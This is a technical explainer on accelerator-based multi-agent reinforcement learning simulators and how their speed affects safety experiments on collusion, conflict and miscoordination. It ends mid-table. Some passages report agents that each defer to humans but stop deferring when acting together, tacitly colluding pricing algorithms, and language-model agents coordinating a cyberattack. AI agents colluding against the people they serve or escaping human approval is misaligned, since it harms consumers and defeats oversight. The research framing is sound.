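# How fast parallel simulation changes which multi-agent safety experiments are feasible

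## What a multi-agent safety experiment measures and why it was expensive

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared world. Most of the research tries to make agents better at tasks such as winning a video game or controlling traffic signals. A smaller body of work uses the same methods to study safety. Researchers train a group of agents and record whether the group does harm, how often, and under what conditions. Nearly all of this happens in simulation, so the simulator's speed limits what researchers can learn. For years, simulators ran on ordinary processors (CPUs). Newer ones run on accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs that perform many calculations at once, and they shorten training by factors of tens to thousands. Whether that helps with a given safety question depends on what researchers have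 to count to answer it.

### Two sellers who learn prices

Take two sellers, A and B, who offer the same product to ten buyers. In each round both post a price of 2, 3 or 4. Every buyer takes one unit from the cheaper seller, and the buyers split evenly when the prices match. Leaving costs aside, A's profit per round is:

| | B charges 2 | B charges 3 | B charges 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A charges 2** | 10 | 20 | 20 |
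| **A charges 3** | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| **A charges 4** | 0 | 0 | 20 |

These rules are the *environment*. Each seller is an *agent*, a program that observes the previous round's prices, chooses a price, and receives a *reward*, here its profit. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. It can be a lookup table in a market this small, but larger problems need a neural network. An *environment step* is one update of the market after both sellers post their prices, and an *episode* is a sequence of steps from start to finish, say a hundred rounds.

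The agent learns to maximise its return, the sum of present and future rewards r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose B answers any price cut by charging 2 for ever. If A stays at 4, it earns 20 a round, worth 20/(1−γ). If A cuts to 3, it earns 30 once and at best 10 a round afterwards, worth at most 30 + 10γ/(1−γ). Staying at 4 is worth more whenever γ is above one half. Two sellers can therefore keep prices at the highest level without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion.

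A *training run* is one complete learning process, from policies that act more or less at random to the policies the researcher examines. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, distinguish algorithms that estimate how valuable actions are from algorithms that adjust the policy directly. Q-learning, which is of the first kind, estimates the return that follows each action in each situation, corrects the estimate after every reward, and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which is of the second kind, makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, in updates small enough that one batch of experience cannot change the policy drastically. In both, the starting policy and the actions the agent tries are partly random. The *seed* is the number that fixes these random choices,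 so different seeds give independent runs. In *self-play*, a policy trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, for example when one program learns to sell by playing both sellers.

In the two-seller problem, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, each agent's learning changes the problem the other one faces. While B charges 4, A does best at 3 and earns 30. B then learns to charge 2, and A's price of 3 earns nothing. A's estimate of what that price earns is now badly wrong, although the market's rules haven't changed. Single-agent algorithms typically assume, as Maisonhaute and colleagues note, that the same action in the same situation keeps the same expected reward. That assumption fails with two learners, and chance events early in a run can decide whether prices settle low, settle high or cycle endlessly.

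### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts multi-agent failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal act in incompatible ways. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate but people want them to compete.

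Under this scheme, two sellers who settle on a price of 4 have colluded, and buyers pay twice what they would at a price of 2. But if the agents were fishing boats, and an oversized catch took the place of a price cut, the same restraint would be the outcome everyone hoped for. The experimenter therefore has to decide beforehand which outcome counts as a failure, because the rewards alone don't determine it.

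To test miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The result shows that two agents can each follow a sound rule and still block the way, but it doesn't estimate how often this would happen on a road, because the researchers chose conventions that clash. Their example of conflict is a benchmark in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

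German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with any competition. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the algorithms learned to collude, though they infer it from margins. Researchers can rerun a simulated market with different random choices, which they can't do with the real one, and can also inspect the resulting policies.

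Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which arise from incentives and may get worse as systems become more capable. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Anderson argued that fully cooperative training may make large-scale collusion more likely, while competitive training may lead to exploitation and conflict. Researchers who measure only one of the three failures can therefore miss that reducing it made another worse.

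### Why testing each agent alone is not enough

It would be far cheaper to test each agent separately and declare the group safe if they all passed, and this is roughly what developers do. Hammond and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers build and test AI systems in isolation. A year and a half later, Anderson found hardly any multi-agent tests in the safety documents that accompany new models.

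The shortcut fails even in a very simple mathematical model. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) studies agents that can act at once, wait for a human's approval, or switch themselves off. An agent is *corrigible* if waiting is at least as good, by its own estimate, as the alternatives. If it believes that its action has an average value μ with uncertainty σ, and that the human errs to a degree β, it waits exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). The threshold rises with σ, so a more uncertain agent defers to the human in more cases. With σ = 2 and β = 1 the threshold is 2, so an agent that expects a benefit of 1.5 waits, while one that expects a benefit of 3 acts without asking.

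Two individually corrigible agents stay corrigible as a group if the value of both acting together is just the sum of the two separate values. Agrawal and colleagues call this result knife-edge. Under several other ways of combining the values, agents that would each wait alone no longer wait when together, because the value of one agent's action depends on what the other does. This shows that safe agents don't necessarily make a safe group. Anderson extends the worry to monitoring and dangerous capabilities, citing the 2026 incidents in which language-model agents coordinated a real cyberattack. Because the theorem concerns two idealised agents, it can't be used to estimate how often trained groups go wrong, so researchers have to train groups to find out.

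### More steps, more runs or more agents

Faster simulation can increase the number of steps in a run, the number of independent runs, or the number of agents in one world, but these increases are not interchangeable.

An experiment has to run for enough steps for the agents to finish learning. If a researcher stops the market while both sellers are still trying prices at random, the researcher will see no collusion, even if the sellers would have learned to collude later. Measuring how often a trained policy fails can also take many steps, because a policy that fails once in 100,000 episodes will usually show no failures in a test of 1,000.

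Measuring *prevalence*, the share of training runs in which a behaviour appears, requires more runs. One run of the two-seller market, however long, gives only one data point on whether these algorithms tend to collude. A single run can use many *parallel environments*, copies of the market that all feed experience to the same policies. These copies add steps and variety, but the run still produces only one pair of trained sellers. *TANDEM* (2026), a comparison of multi-agent training methods, trained each method on roughly 12,000 distinct worlds and tested it on 100 unseen ones, but used a single seed, which gave one trained policy per method. The paper explains that it gave up repeated seeds to cover a wider range of worlds within a fixed compute budget, and it limits its conclusions to that one seed. This design is defensible for comparing finished policies, but it could not support a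 claim about prevalence.

Results can vary enough between seeds to change which method looks better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that in a set of Atari games, a change that only added random noise looked like an improvement more than half the time when researchers compared average scores from five runs per game. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, three seeds were not enough to tell which method was better. Averaged over tasks, the confidence interval shrank from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds, it was around 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest.

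An experiment needs more agents in each world when the behaviour it studies depends on many agents interacting, such as a convention spreading, a shared resource running out, or a price war drawing in one seller after another. Running a two-seller market a thousand times gives very precise results about two-seller markets but little information about a market with fifty sellers. The German margins are some evidence that the number of competitors matters. The computation required grows quickly with the number of sellers, because two sellers with three prices each can produce 9 price combinations in a round, while ten can produce 59,049.

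### What ordinary processors allowed

A CPU has a modest number of cores, and each does its calculations largely in sequence. Traditionally, the CPU simulates the environment while a GPU runs the agents' neural networks. At every step, observations go to the GPU and actions come back, and one processor often waits for the other. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023), which presents a library of environments that run on accelerators, gives two reasons why this problem is worst in multi-agent training: several agents must be trained at once, and each needs more experience because the others keep changing and it sees only part of the world.

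The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, the most popular test in the field, runs battles inside a commercial video game. Rutherford and colleagues measured one copy at 83 steps per second with five units on each side, and at 27 steps per second with 27 units against 30. A typical training run lasted 2 million steps, according to *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022). At those speeds, the simulation alone takes almost 7 hours for the small battle and more than 20 for the large one. Testing four algorithms on fourteen battle maps, with the ten runs each that Gorsane and colleagues recommend, would take about five months at the faster speed. Laboratories could finish sooner by spreading the work over many processors, but they still had to pay for the processor time.

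A slow game engine was only part of the reason training took so long. On a much simpler task, in which particles move about a flat surface, the original CPU-based environment ran at 83,000 steps per second, enough for 2 million steps in under half a minute. But a single training run on a task from that family took 70 minutes with the older software. Unless the run was far longer than usual, most of that time was spent choosing actions, moving data and updating networks.

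Researchers saved computation by testing their methods less thoroughly. Gorsane and colleagues surveyed 75 papers on cooperative agents published from 2016 to 2022. Rutherford and colleagues, citing this survey, report that half of the papers tested their methods in one environment and a further 30% in two. A third gave no proper measure of uncertainty, and most relied on few independent runs, which Gorsane and colleagues attribute to the cost of computing. Testing in so few environments could change a conclusion. When Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed published StarCraft results, the algorithm QMIX beat its rival VDN across all fourteen maps, as the original paper had found, but the advantage disappeared on a plausible selection of six of those maps.

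The survey covers only cooperative tasks, so it is directly relevant to miscoordination but much less so to conflict or collusion. It also concerns which algorithm scores higher on average, which is easier to establish than how often training produces a harmful group. Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, examined 29 further papers from 2022 and found that the choice of environments had not become more diverse. Of these papers, 31% reported how widely their results varied, compared with 34% before. Some papers still use few runs. *MAGIC* (2026), another paper on multi-agent training, used five seeds, and *TANDEM*, five months later, used one.

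## How a whole training experiment runs on one chip

A training run repeats one cycle, the *training update*, hundreds or thousands of times. The agents act in their environment for a while, and the learning algorithm then adjusts their policies in light of the rewards. Flavin and Sen (2026), in *A High-Throughput Compute-Efficient POMDP Hide-And-Seek-Engine (HASE)*, train PPO agents on 128 parallel copies of a search game and let each copy run for 128 steps before the policies change. In the older pipeline, an update of that size goes as follows:

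1. The CPU advances all 128 copies by one step and records what each agent observes.
2. The CPU copies the observations to a staging area in main memory, and from there they go to the GPU's own memory.
3. The GPU runs the policy networks and chooses the actions.
4. The actions go back to the CPU, which can now compute the next step.
5. After 128 such round trips the GPU holds 16,384 steps of experience, which it uses to adjust the networks.

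A run of 10 million steps takes about 610 updates, or about 78,000 round trips. Adding parallel copies gathers more experience per trip but doesn't eliminate the trips. Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* that the same trips slowed down robotics research.

An *accelerator-native environment* removes the round trips because the accelerator computes the environment's rules as well as the networks. The CPU launches the program, and the accelerator then advances the copies, chooses the actions, stores the experience in its own memory and updates the policies. It sends back only results such as average rewards and trained networks. Farr (2026), in *Abstractions for Scaling Reinforcement Learning in JAX*, describes the usual form of this design, Anakin, as a single compiled program that chooses actions,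 steps the environment and learns.

*Jaxnasium* (Ponse, Plaat and Moerland, 2026) traces the approach back to WarpDrive, whose developers wrote environments directly in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs. Most machine-learning researchers work in Python and found this laborious. JAX, a Python library for calculations on arrays of numbers, let them write the rules in Python, which a compiler then translates into accelerator code. But the compiler accepts only certain kinds of Python, which affects what researchers can simulate.

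### The environment as a pure function

A conventional environment is an object that stores its current state and overwrites it at every step. JAX needs a *pure function* instead: one whose outputs depend only on its inputs, and which changes nothing outside itself. The program has to hand the state to the function and take the new state back:

step(key, state, actions) → new state, observations, rewards

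JAX computes random draws from the *key*, and the program supplies a fresh key at each step. A pure function can't use an ordinary random-number generator, because that keeps a hidden record that changes with each draw. The same key, state and actions always give the same result, so a researcher who sees something odd in step 70,000 can recreate that step exactly.

The following pseudocode trains two agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent cooperates or defects in every round. Mutual cooperation earns 3 points each and mutual defection 1 each. If only one agent defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Each move has a 5% chance of being switched to the other action, so that the example includes a use of the random key.

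```
PAYOFF = [[3, 0],       # my points: row = my move, column = the other's
          [5, 1]]       # 0 = cooperate, 1 = defect

def step(key, state, actions):
    slip    = random(key, 2) < 0.05
    a, b    = where(slip, 1 - actions, actions)
    rewards = [PAYOFF[a][b], PAYOFF[b][a]]
    obs     = [[a, b], [b, a]]            # last round, own move first
    return state + 1, obs, rewards        # state = rounds played

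def train(seed):
    k_policy, k_games, k_run = split(key_from(seed), 3)
    policies    = new_policies(k_policy)  # one pair of agents
    states, obs = vmap(reset)(split(k_games, N_GAMES))

    def one_round(carry, key):
        policies, states, obs = carry
        k_act, k_step = split(key, 2)
        actions = choose(policies, obs, k_act)
        states, new_obs, rewards = vmap(step)(
            split(k_step, N_GAMES), states, actions)
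        return (policies, states, new_obs), (obs, actions, rewards)

    def one_update(carry, key):
        carry, experience = scan(one_round, carry, split(key, N_ROUNDS))
        policies, states, obs = carry
        policies = learn(policies, experience)
        return (policies, states, obs), average_reward(experience)

    return scan(one_update, (policies, states, obs),
                split(k_run, N_UPDATES))

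results = jit(vmap(train))(seeds)         # seeds = 0, 1, ..., 99
```

The experiment uses three JAX operations to run on one chip. The first, `vmap` (short for vectorising map), turns a function written for one case into a function for many. The rules in `step` describe a single game, and `vmap(step)` applies them to `N_GAMES` games at once without a loop in the code.

`scan` is a loop that the compiler can translate along with the rest of the program. It calls a function repeatedly, passes one result of each call (the `carry`) to the next, and stacks the function's other outputs. Here an inner `scan` runs the rounds and an outer one repeats the updates. With an ordinary Python loop, the CPU would launch every step separately. Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026), in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, sped up a simple pole-balancing task 3.2 times just by replacing such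 a loop with `scan`.

`jit` (just-in-time compilation) translates a complete function into accelerator code the first time the program calls it. Because the compiler works on the whole calculation at once, it can merge many small operations into a few large ones. Compilation took between 3 and 45 seconds for the environments that Karten and colleagues built, which is short compared with a half-hour run but a nuisance for someone who changes a rule and wants to see the effect immediately.

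### Parallel games and parallel seeds

In the pseudocode, `vmap(step)` runs many copies of the environment in parallel to collect more experience for each training run, while `vmap(train)` runs the whole training process many times in parallel so that the results can be compared. A report of "100,000 parallel environments" could refer to either or to a mixture.

The inner axis is games. If `N_GAMES` is 1,000, one pair of agents plays 1,000 games in parallel, and `learn` uses the pooled experience to update the pair's policies once. More games give each update more data and also change what the agents learn. The outer axis is seeds. With 100 seeds, the program creates 100 pairs of agents, each with its own starting policies, random choices and 1,000 games, and the pairs share no experience.

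If 40 of the 100 pairs end up defecting against each other, the estimated prevalence of mutual defection is 40%, based on 100 independent runs. If a researcher instead used the same hardware to run a single seed with 100,000 games and found mutual defection in 40% of them, the figure would describe only that one pair.

The same distinction applies when a run is spread over several accelerators. Farr compares twelve libraries by whether they train independent policies in parallel or share one policy update across several devices. His own library, BOONTA, shares the update. Each GPU simulates some of the environments, and the GPUs combine their results to update one set of policies, so using eight GPUs finishes a run sooner but doesn't produce more runs. PureJaxRL and Rejax, two libraries of learning algorithms in JAX, vectorise whole training runs, as in the last line of the pseudocode. Rutherford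 and colleagues trained 1,024 independent runs this way on a single accelerator.

The outer axis can also carry settings, such as the discount rate γ. In the two-seller market, a researcher could train pairs of sellers at fifty values of γ at once to see where high prices begin to hold. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) describes experiments that multiply parallel environments by seeds and by settings, which quickly adds up to thousands of environments. But because all the runs in a batch execute the same compiled program, they perform the same number of updates, and a run that settles early can't stop and free its place. For the same reason, if a setting changes the size of an array, as the number of sellers or the width of a network does, each value needs its own batch.

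### Fixed sizes and branches

The compiler has to know the size of every array in advance, which is awkward when the number of objects in the simulated world changes. Programmers usually handle this with padding, which means making each array long enough for the largest possible number of objects and marking the unused slots. When Karten and colleagues converted a card game, they replaced each player's hand with an array as long as the largest legal hand and put a special value in the empty slots.

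Rutherford and colleagues likewise fix the maximum number of agents when they create an environment. An agent that drops out early submits dummy actions until the episode ends, and agents in turn-based games submit them while they wait. A market that sellers can enter and leave would work the same way. If it had room for 50 sellers but only 10 were active on average, four fifths of the seller computations would be for empty places.

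How much a higher population limit slows a simulation depends on the rest of the simulated world. *Factoriax* (Beurskens, Tomilin and Simão, 2026) presents a factory-building game with a hard limit on the number of machines. Raising that limit from half the standard value to twice the standard value made a simulation take around 40% longer on the smaller maps, but almost five times as long on a map of 128 by 128 tiles. This directly affects studies of growing populations, because every step requires the computation for the largest population, even while the population is still small.

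If-statements cause a different kind of waste. A GPU runs its threads in groups that execute the same instruction together. If games in a group need different branches of an if-statement, the group has to go through both, which programmers call *warp divergence*. JAX code therefore computes both results for every game and keeps the one that applies, as `where` does with the slips in the pseudocode. JAX's conditional, `cond`, normally executes only the branch it needs. But according to the JAX documentation, `vmap` converts `cond` into `select`, which generally evaluates both branches, although the compiler can sometimes skip part of the work.

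For a slip in the prisoner's dilemma, the extra computation is negligible. PokeJAX, Karten and colleagues' version of a Pokémon battle simulator, is an extreme case. Players choose among 1,370 moves with different effects, and the program computes all 1,370 effects at every step and discards nearly all of them. It was still far faster than the original, which Karten and colleagues attribute to compilation and to running tens of thousands of battles at once. The design is less efficient when one branch is rarely needed and slow to compute. If two trading agents occasionally call in an arbitrator who searches through thousands of settlements, every copy of the market runs that search at every step.

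Because of these restrictions, researchers usually have to rewrite an environment before running it on an accelerator. Karten and colleagues gave that work to AI coding agents. PokeJAX replaced more than 100,000 lines of code and cost an estimated $6 in model fees, so labour is now a much weaker reason to stay with a slow simulator. Errors are the greater worry. When translating a simulation of a running robot, an agent that could compare only complete episodes failed to converge in 42 attempts, because it couldn't trace the failures to faults such as a wrong sign in one of the forces. Tests of the individual components caught such faults immediately.

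As a final check, Karten and colleagues trained policies in each version of an environment and scored them in the other. All five translations passed. The researchers concede that a stronger policy might reach states their test policies never visited and expose a difference there. Safety researchers have particular reason to repeat the check after training, because agents that learn to exploit a bug in the rules can appear to have learned something about each other.

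### Memory and replay buffers

The compiled program's environments, networks and recent experience must all fit in the accelerator's memory. Beurskens and colleagues found that memory was the main limit on how many copies of their game could run together, and that adding copies helped less once the GPU spent its time reading and writing data. PokeJAX used about 28 GB of a graphics card's 32 GB to run 65,000 parallel battles, so a second seed with as many battles would not fit. Ten seeds would have to run with around 6,500 battles each. The experimenter therefore has to choose between more seeds and more battles per seed, depending on the research question.

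Storing data efficiently can save a lot of memory. *JaxMARL-HFT* (Mohl, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates a stock exchange in which learning agents trade against a recording of real orders. An earlier simulator cut the recording into windows and padded them to equal length. *JaxMARL-HFT* stores the orders as one continuous block and keeps an index of where each episode begins. A year of orders for Amazon shares, about 400 million, then takes up 4 GB and leaves most of the card's memory free for training.

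Some learning algorithms need far more memory than others. PPO learns from the latest batch of experience and then discards it. Deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of actions, stores old steps in a *replay buffer* and samples them repeatedly. Flavin and Sen's buffer holds a million steps. With ten agents that each observe 1,000 four-byte numbers, the observations alone would fill 40 GB, and every additional seed would need its own buffer. Farr points out that the buffer also grows with the number of parallel environments if each environment keeps a history of the same length. BOONTA divides the buffer among the GPUs, so each GPU stores and samples the experience it collected.

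Rutherford and colleagues left the card game Hanabi and the largest battles out of their comparison of PPO with Q-learning because Q-learning's buffers of past experience took up too much memory. The speedups therefore favour algorithms like PPO, and a researcher testing whether a harmful outcome depends on the algorithm will find the PPO half of the experiment much easier to run. Q-learning with a lookup table, as in a small pricing market, avoids this problem because it stores no past experience.

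### Agents of different types

`vmap` requires all the cases it handles together to have arrays of the same shape. Fifty sellers with networks of the same size meet this condition even if each has learned a different policy, but agents that observe different things or choose from different sets of actions do not.

Mohl and colleagues had to handle observations of different sizes because their exchange has several kinds of trader. Market makers offer to buy and to sell and try to earn the difference, execution agents have to buy or sell a given quantity within a set time, and directional traders bet on price movements. One agent might observe a few hand-picked statistics while another reads encoded order messages, an input that can be orders of magnitude larger. Padding the short observation to the length of the long one would waste almost all of the space.

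Mohl and colleagues loop through the agent types in ordinary Python and apply `vmap` to all agents within each type. A second `vmap` runs thousands of trading episodes in parallel. The program then combines all agents' orders into one list and shuffles it so that no type gains an advantage from its position in the loop. The simulator adds the recorded orders, matches buyers with sellers and calculates the rewards. Each type has its own network, so a market maker can learn about execution agents only from what it observes in the market.

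With ten market makers and ten execution agents, the loop runs twice per step. With twenty agents that all differ in shape, it would run twenty times and lose most of the benefit. Jaxnasium, by Ponse and colleagues, uses a simpler rule. It vectorises the agents if they all have identical shapes and otherwise runs each one separately. A large population can therefore be simulated efficiently if all its agents have the same shape, or if they fall into a few types and the software groups them by type. This suits experiments on how a convention spreads among similar agents better than experiments on mixed populations, in which agents from different developers have different inputs and abilities.

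### Other ways to build a fast simulator

Some environments, including commercial games, can't be part of a compiled JAX program. For these, Farr describes a second architecture, Sebulba, which keeps simulation and learning separate but runs them at the same time. While the learner updates the policies on one batch of experience, actors collect the next. Both sides wait less than in the older pipeline, but the actors use slightly outdated policies, and a slow actor can hold up the learner.

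Other developers wrote new engines. The descriptions of Isaac Gym, Madrona and VMAS by Rutherford and colleagues, of HASE by Flavin and Sen, and of PufferLib by Suarez (2025), in *PufferLib 2.0*, show how much the designs differ:

| Engine | Where the environment runs | What researchers write | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAX environments | GPU, TPU or similar chip | Python, within JAX's restrictions | Games, markets, simple physics |
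| Isaac Gym | NVIDIA GPU | Python around a ready-made physics engine | Robots |
| Madrona | GPU | C++ | Games and other custom worlds |
| VMAS | Accelerator, through PyTorch | Python | Groups of robots in two dimensions |
| PufferLib 2.0 | CPU | C | Small, very fast games |
| HASE | CPU | Maps and settings for a C++ engine | Search and hide-and-seek |

Isaac Gym removes the transfers, and researchers don't have to write any physics. Joshi and colleagues explain that it gives the training program direct access to the simulation's state in GPU memory, so observations, actions and rewards all stay there. They used it to run fifty different manipulation tasks in parallel, with blocks of environments reserved for each task. Its successor, Isaac Lab, is also built for robotics. Both work very well for studying whether several robots collide, but they are of little use for studying prices. Madrona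 is more general, and Mohl and colleagues name it as the basis of GPU simulators for self-driving, but researchers have to write the simulated world in C++. VMAS instead uses PyTorch, a Python library that many researchers already use to write their networks, and specialises in two-dimensional physics.

The developers of PufferLib and HASE concluded that a well-written program on an ordinary CPU is fast enough. Suarez reports twelve environments that each run at a million steps per second. PufferAI's *PufferLib 3.0*, which also documents version 2.0, explains how the library hides the remaining delays. One group of environments steps while the network computes actions for another, and each environment writes its observations directly into shared memory. Version 5.0 has builds for both NVIDIA GPUs and CPUs, so this account applies to the earlier releases.

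Flavin and Sen argue that GPUs are a poor match for many multi-agent worlds. HASE has walls, terrain that only some agents can cross, radio messages, and searchers who get stuck and need rescue, all of which add branches to the code. A CPU handles branches well because it predicts which way each one will go. When Flavin and Sen replaced a visibility check with branch-free arithmetic, HASE became slower because nearly every tile is still unseen early in an episode, so the CPU almost always predicts correctly and the extra arithmetic is wasted.

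That experiment ran on a CPU, so it doesn't show how the same world would perform on a GPU. Flavin and Sen rely on earlier work for the claim about GPUs, and they benchmark HASE against slower CPU versions. PokeJAX is evidence against a strong form of the claim, since its rules branch 1,370 ways and it ran thousands of times faster than the program it replaced. But that program was a single-threaded server for human players, and PokeJAX's advantage would have been smaller against an engine tuned as carefully as HASE.

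In HASE, the environment accounts for about 10 of the 400 seconds of a PPO run, so even an infinitely fast environment would shorten the run by only 2.5%. *Octax* (2025), which presents arcade games in JAX, criticizes CPU engines on other grounds, because the data still have to travel to the GPU during training and researchers have to write C. Karten and colleagues measured how much splitting the work between chips can slow training. They rewrote PufferLib's Pong in JAX and found that the game alone ran 4.6 times as fast as the C version, while complete PPO training ran 42 times as fast. Most of the gain therefore came from compiling the game and the learning into one program, and a faster C engine could not have produced it.

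With a CPU engine, researchers also lose the outer axis of the pseudocode. They can still train many seeds by starting separate processes, and Flavin and Sen give advice on how to arrange them, but the processes compete for the same cores. This limitation is a strong reason to use JAX for an experiment that needs a thousand short runs of a small market, but it matters less when the networks are large. With 200-million-parameter networks, simulation took at most 4% of training time in all the fast single-agent environments that Karten and colleagues profiled, including those that ran on a CPU.

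Karten and colleagues choose the chip to suit the environment. They use JAX on the GPU for worlds with a small state that benefit from running in thousands of copies, and Rust on the CPU for worlds that need a lot of memory or a long sequence of dependent steps, such as a Game Boy emulator. *PowerZooJax* (2026) compares both designs on five electricity-grid tasks. Moving to the GPU helped most where the CPU version had to call a numerical solver at every step, and least where each step was simple arithmetic that the CPU already did quickly.

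## How large the measured speedups are and what they buy

Rutherford and colleagues measured JaxMARL's speedups in 2023 and 2024. A single PPO run on a simple task with moving particles finished about 14 times faster than with older software. A run on SMAX, their simplified version of the StarCraft battles, finished up to 31 times faster. When they trained many runs of the particle task at once, the time per run fell by a factor of 12,500. The 14 and 12,500 figures are for the same task and learning algorithm, so nearly all of the difference between them comes from training many runs at once on one chip.

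With PyMARL, an older library, one run of QMIX, a form of Q-learning for teams, took 70 minutes (4,200 seconds) on the particle task. JaxMARL finished 1,024 runs in 198.4 seconds, or 0.194 seconds per run. That makes JaxMARL about 21,700 times faster per run, close to the 21,500 in the paper.

A single Q-learning run took 130 seconds in JaxMARL, so a researcher who needs only one run gets a speedup of about 32 times. Running 1,024 in parallel took only 68 seconds longer, because a single run with a few particles and a small network leaves most of the chip idle.

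The comparison favors JaxMARL because it sets 1,024 simultaneous runs against old runs done one at a time. A laboratory with a 20-core processor could have started 20 of the old runs together, which would shrink the speedup to a factor of about 1,100 if they didn't slow each other down. With the older software, 1,024 runs add up to 1,195 hours, which is 50 days on one machine or half a day on a hundred. A university group with one machine probably wouldn't have run this experiment without JaxMARL, while a large company could have run it at greater expense.

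### Many slow copies

JaxMARL's throughput measurements show where the speed comes from. These are environment steps per second, added up over all copies, with agents that act at random:

| Environment | Original, 1 copy | JAX, 1 copy | JAX, 100 copies | JAX, 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread (particles) | 83,000 | 5,500 | 520,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Hanabi (card game) | 2,100 | 1,400 | 110,000 | 5,000,000 |
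| StarCraft battle, 5 against 5 | 83 | 540 | 45,000 | 2,700,000 |
| StarCraft battle, 27 against 30 | 27 | 150 | 11,000 | 190,000 |

A single copy of Simple Spread runs 15 times slower in JAX than in the original. With 10,000 copies, JAX runs 480 times as many total steps per second as the original, but each copy advances only 4,000 steps per second. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) also found that a single JAX copy was slower than the original in all nine environments of *SocialJax*, in which agents' private interests conflict with the group's.

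This matters for experiments on long histories. Suppose a researcher wants to simulate one market for 100 million consecutive rounds, and each round takes as long as a step of Simple Spread. The run takes 20 minutes on the CPU and 5 hours on the accelerator. If 10,000 separate markets of 10,000 rounds each would work equally well, the accelerator can run them all in 2.5 seconds.

Adding copies stops helping once the chip is full. Going from 100 to 10,000 copies multiplied throughput by 77 in Simple Spread but by only 17 in the largest battle. In Clean Up, a *SocialJax* game about keeping a river free of pollution, going from 1,024 copies to 4,096 multiplied throughput by 1.4. *PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated a local electricity market with 1,200 households and gained no throughput by going from 64 copies to 1,024, because the 64 copies already contained 76,800 households.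 Large populations fill a chip by themselves, and a second run then takes about as much computing time as the first.

### What the new program is compared with

A speedup figure means little without its baseline. Karten and colleagues timed their JAX simulation of a running robot against three existing simulators. It was 37 times as fast as a standard simulator in a single CPU process, 5 times as fast as Brax (a physics engine written in JAX), and 1.04 times as fast as MJX (Google's hand-optimised engine).

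Better code can account for much of a speedup. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote a simulator of an online strategy game in JAX. On the same 64-thread CPU machine, the old version ran at 8,800 steps per second and the new one at 684,000, a factor of 78. Moving the new version to an H200, a data-centre GPU, raised its speed to 42.8 million steps per second, another factor of 63. Together, the rewrite and the GPU made the simulator about 4,900 times as fast.

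Pan and colleagues isolated the effect of the chip more carefully by running identical environment code entirely on the GPU, entirely on the CPU, and in the older pipeline, which runs the networks on the GPU and the environment on the CPU. With 64 copies, the GPU-only arrangement was between 2.3 and 22 times as fast as the CPU-only one, depending on the market. It was up to 33 times as fast as the older pipeline. In the 1,200-household market, moving only the networks to the GPU was slower than keeping everything on the CPU. Together with the Generals.io result, this suggests that the accelerator itself makes simulation between 2 and 60 times as fast. Larger ratios usually also reflect a slow baseline or many runs sharing a chip.

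The speedup also depends on the number of agents. Mohl and colleagues report that training on their simulated stock exchange is up to 240 times faster than on a CPU with ten market makers and ten execution agents. With five of each, the speedup was 95 to 125 times, and with one of each, only about 5 to 35. It grows mainly because the CPU version slows down much more as agents are added. In the test with one recorded order per step, going from one agent of each type to ten slowed the CPU version by a factor of 43 and the GPU version by a factor of 7. Mohl and colleagues wrote the CPU version themselves because existing trading simulators could not train several agents at once, but they used the same hardware throughout, an L40S GPU, with a 64-core processor for the CPU simulations.

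*Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) simulates a robot that feeds, washes or scratches a person, with both the robot and the person learning. It ran 139 to 412 times as fast as the older Assistive Gym, but the test compared 1,024 copies of *Assistax* on a GPU with one copy of Assistive Gym on a 64-core processor. If all 64 cores had each run a copy at full speed, *Assistax* would have been between 2 and 6 times as fast. Part of the speedup comes from simpler physics, since it builds bodies and furniture from basic shapes and leaves out cloth and other soft materials.

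The unit used to report speed can mislead. *NetForge RL* (2026), a simulator for training agents to defend computer networks, reaches 250,000 environment steps per second on a laptop processor, or a million if each agent's action is counted separately. The paper gives both numbers. Its slower Python engine runs at 144 steps per second, but the paper doesn't report a speedup over it. Dividing 250,000 by 144 gives about 1,700, which would mean little as a speedup because the Python engine does more work in each step.

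### From random actions to full training

Tests with random actions leave out learning, and some also leave out the neural networks. The next table compares speedups from these tests with speedups for complete training. In the electricity row, the test without learning still uses a network to choose actions.

| Environment | Older software | Speedup without learning | Speedup in full training |
|---|---|---|---|
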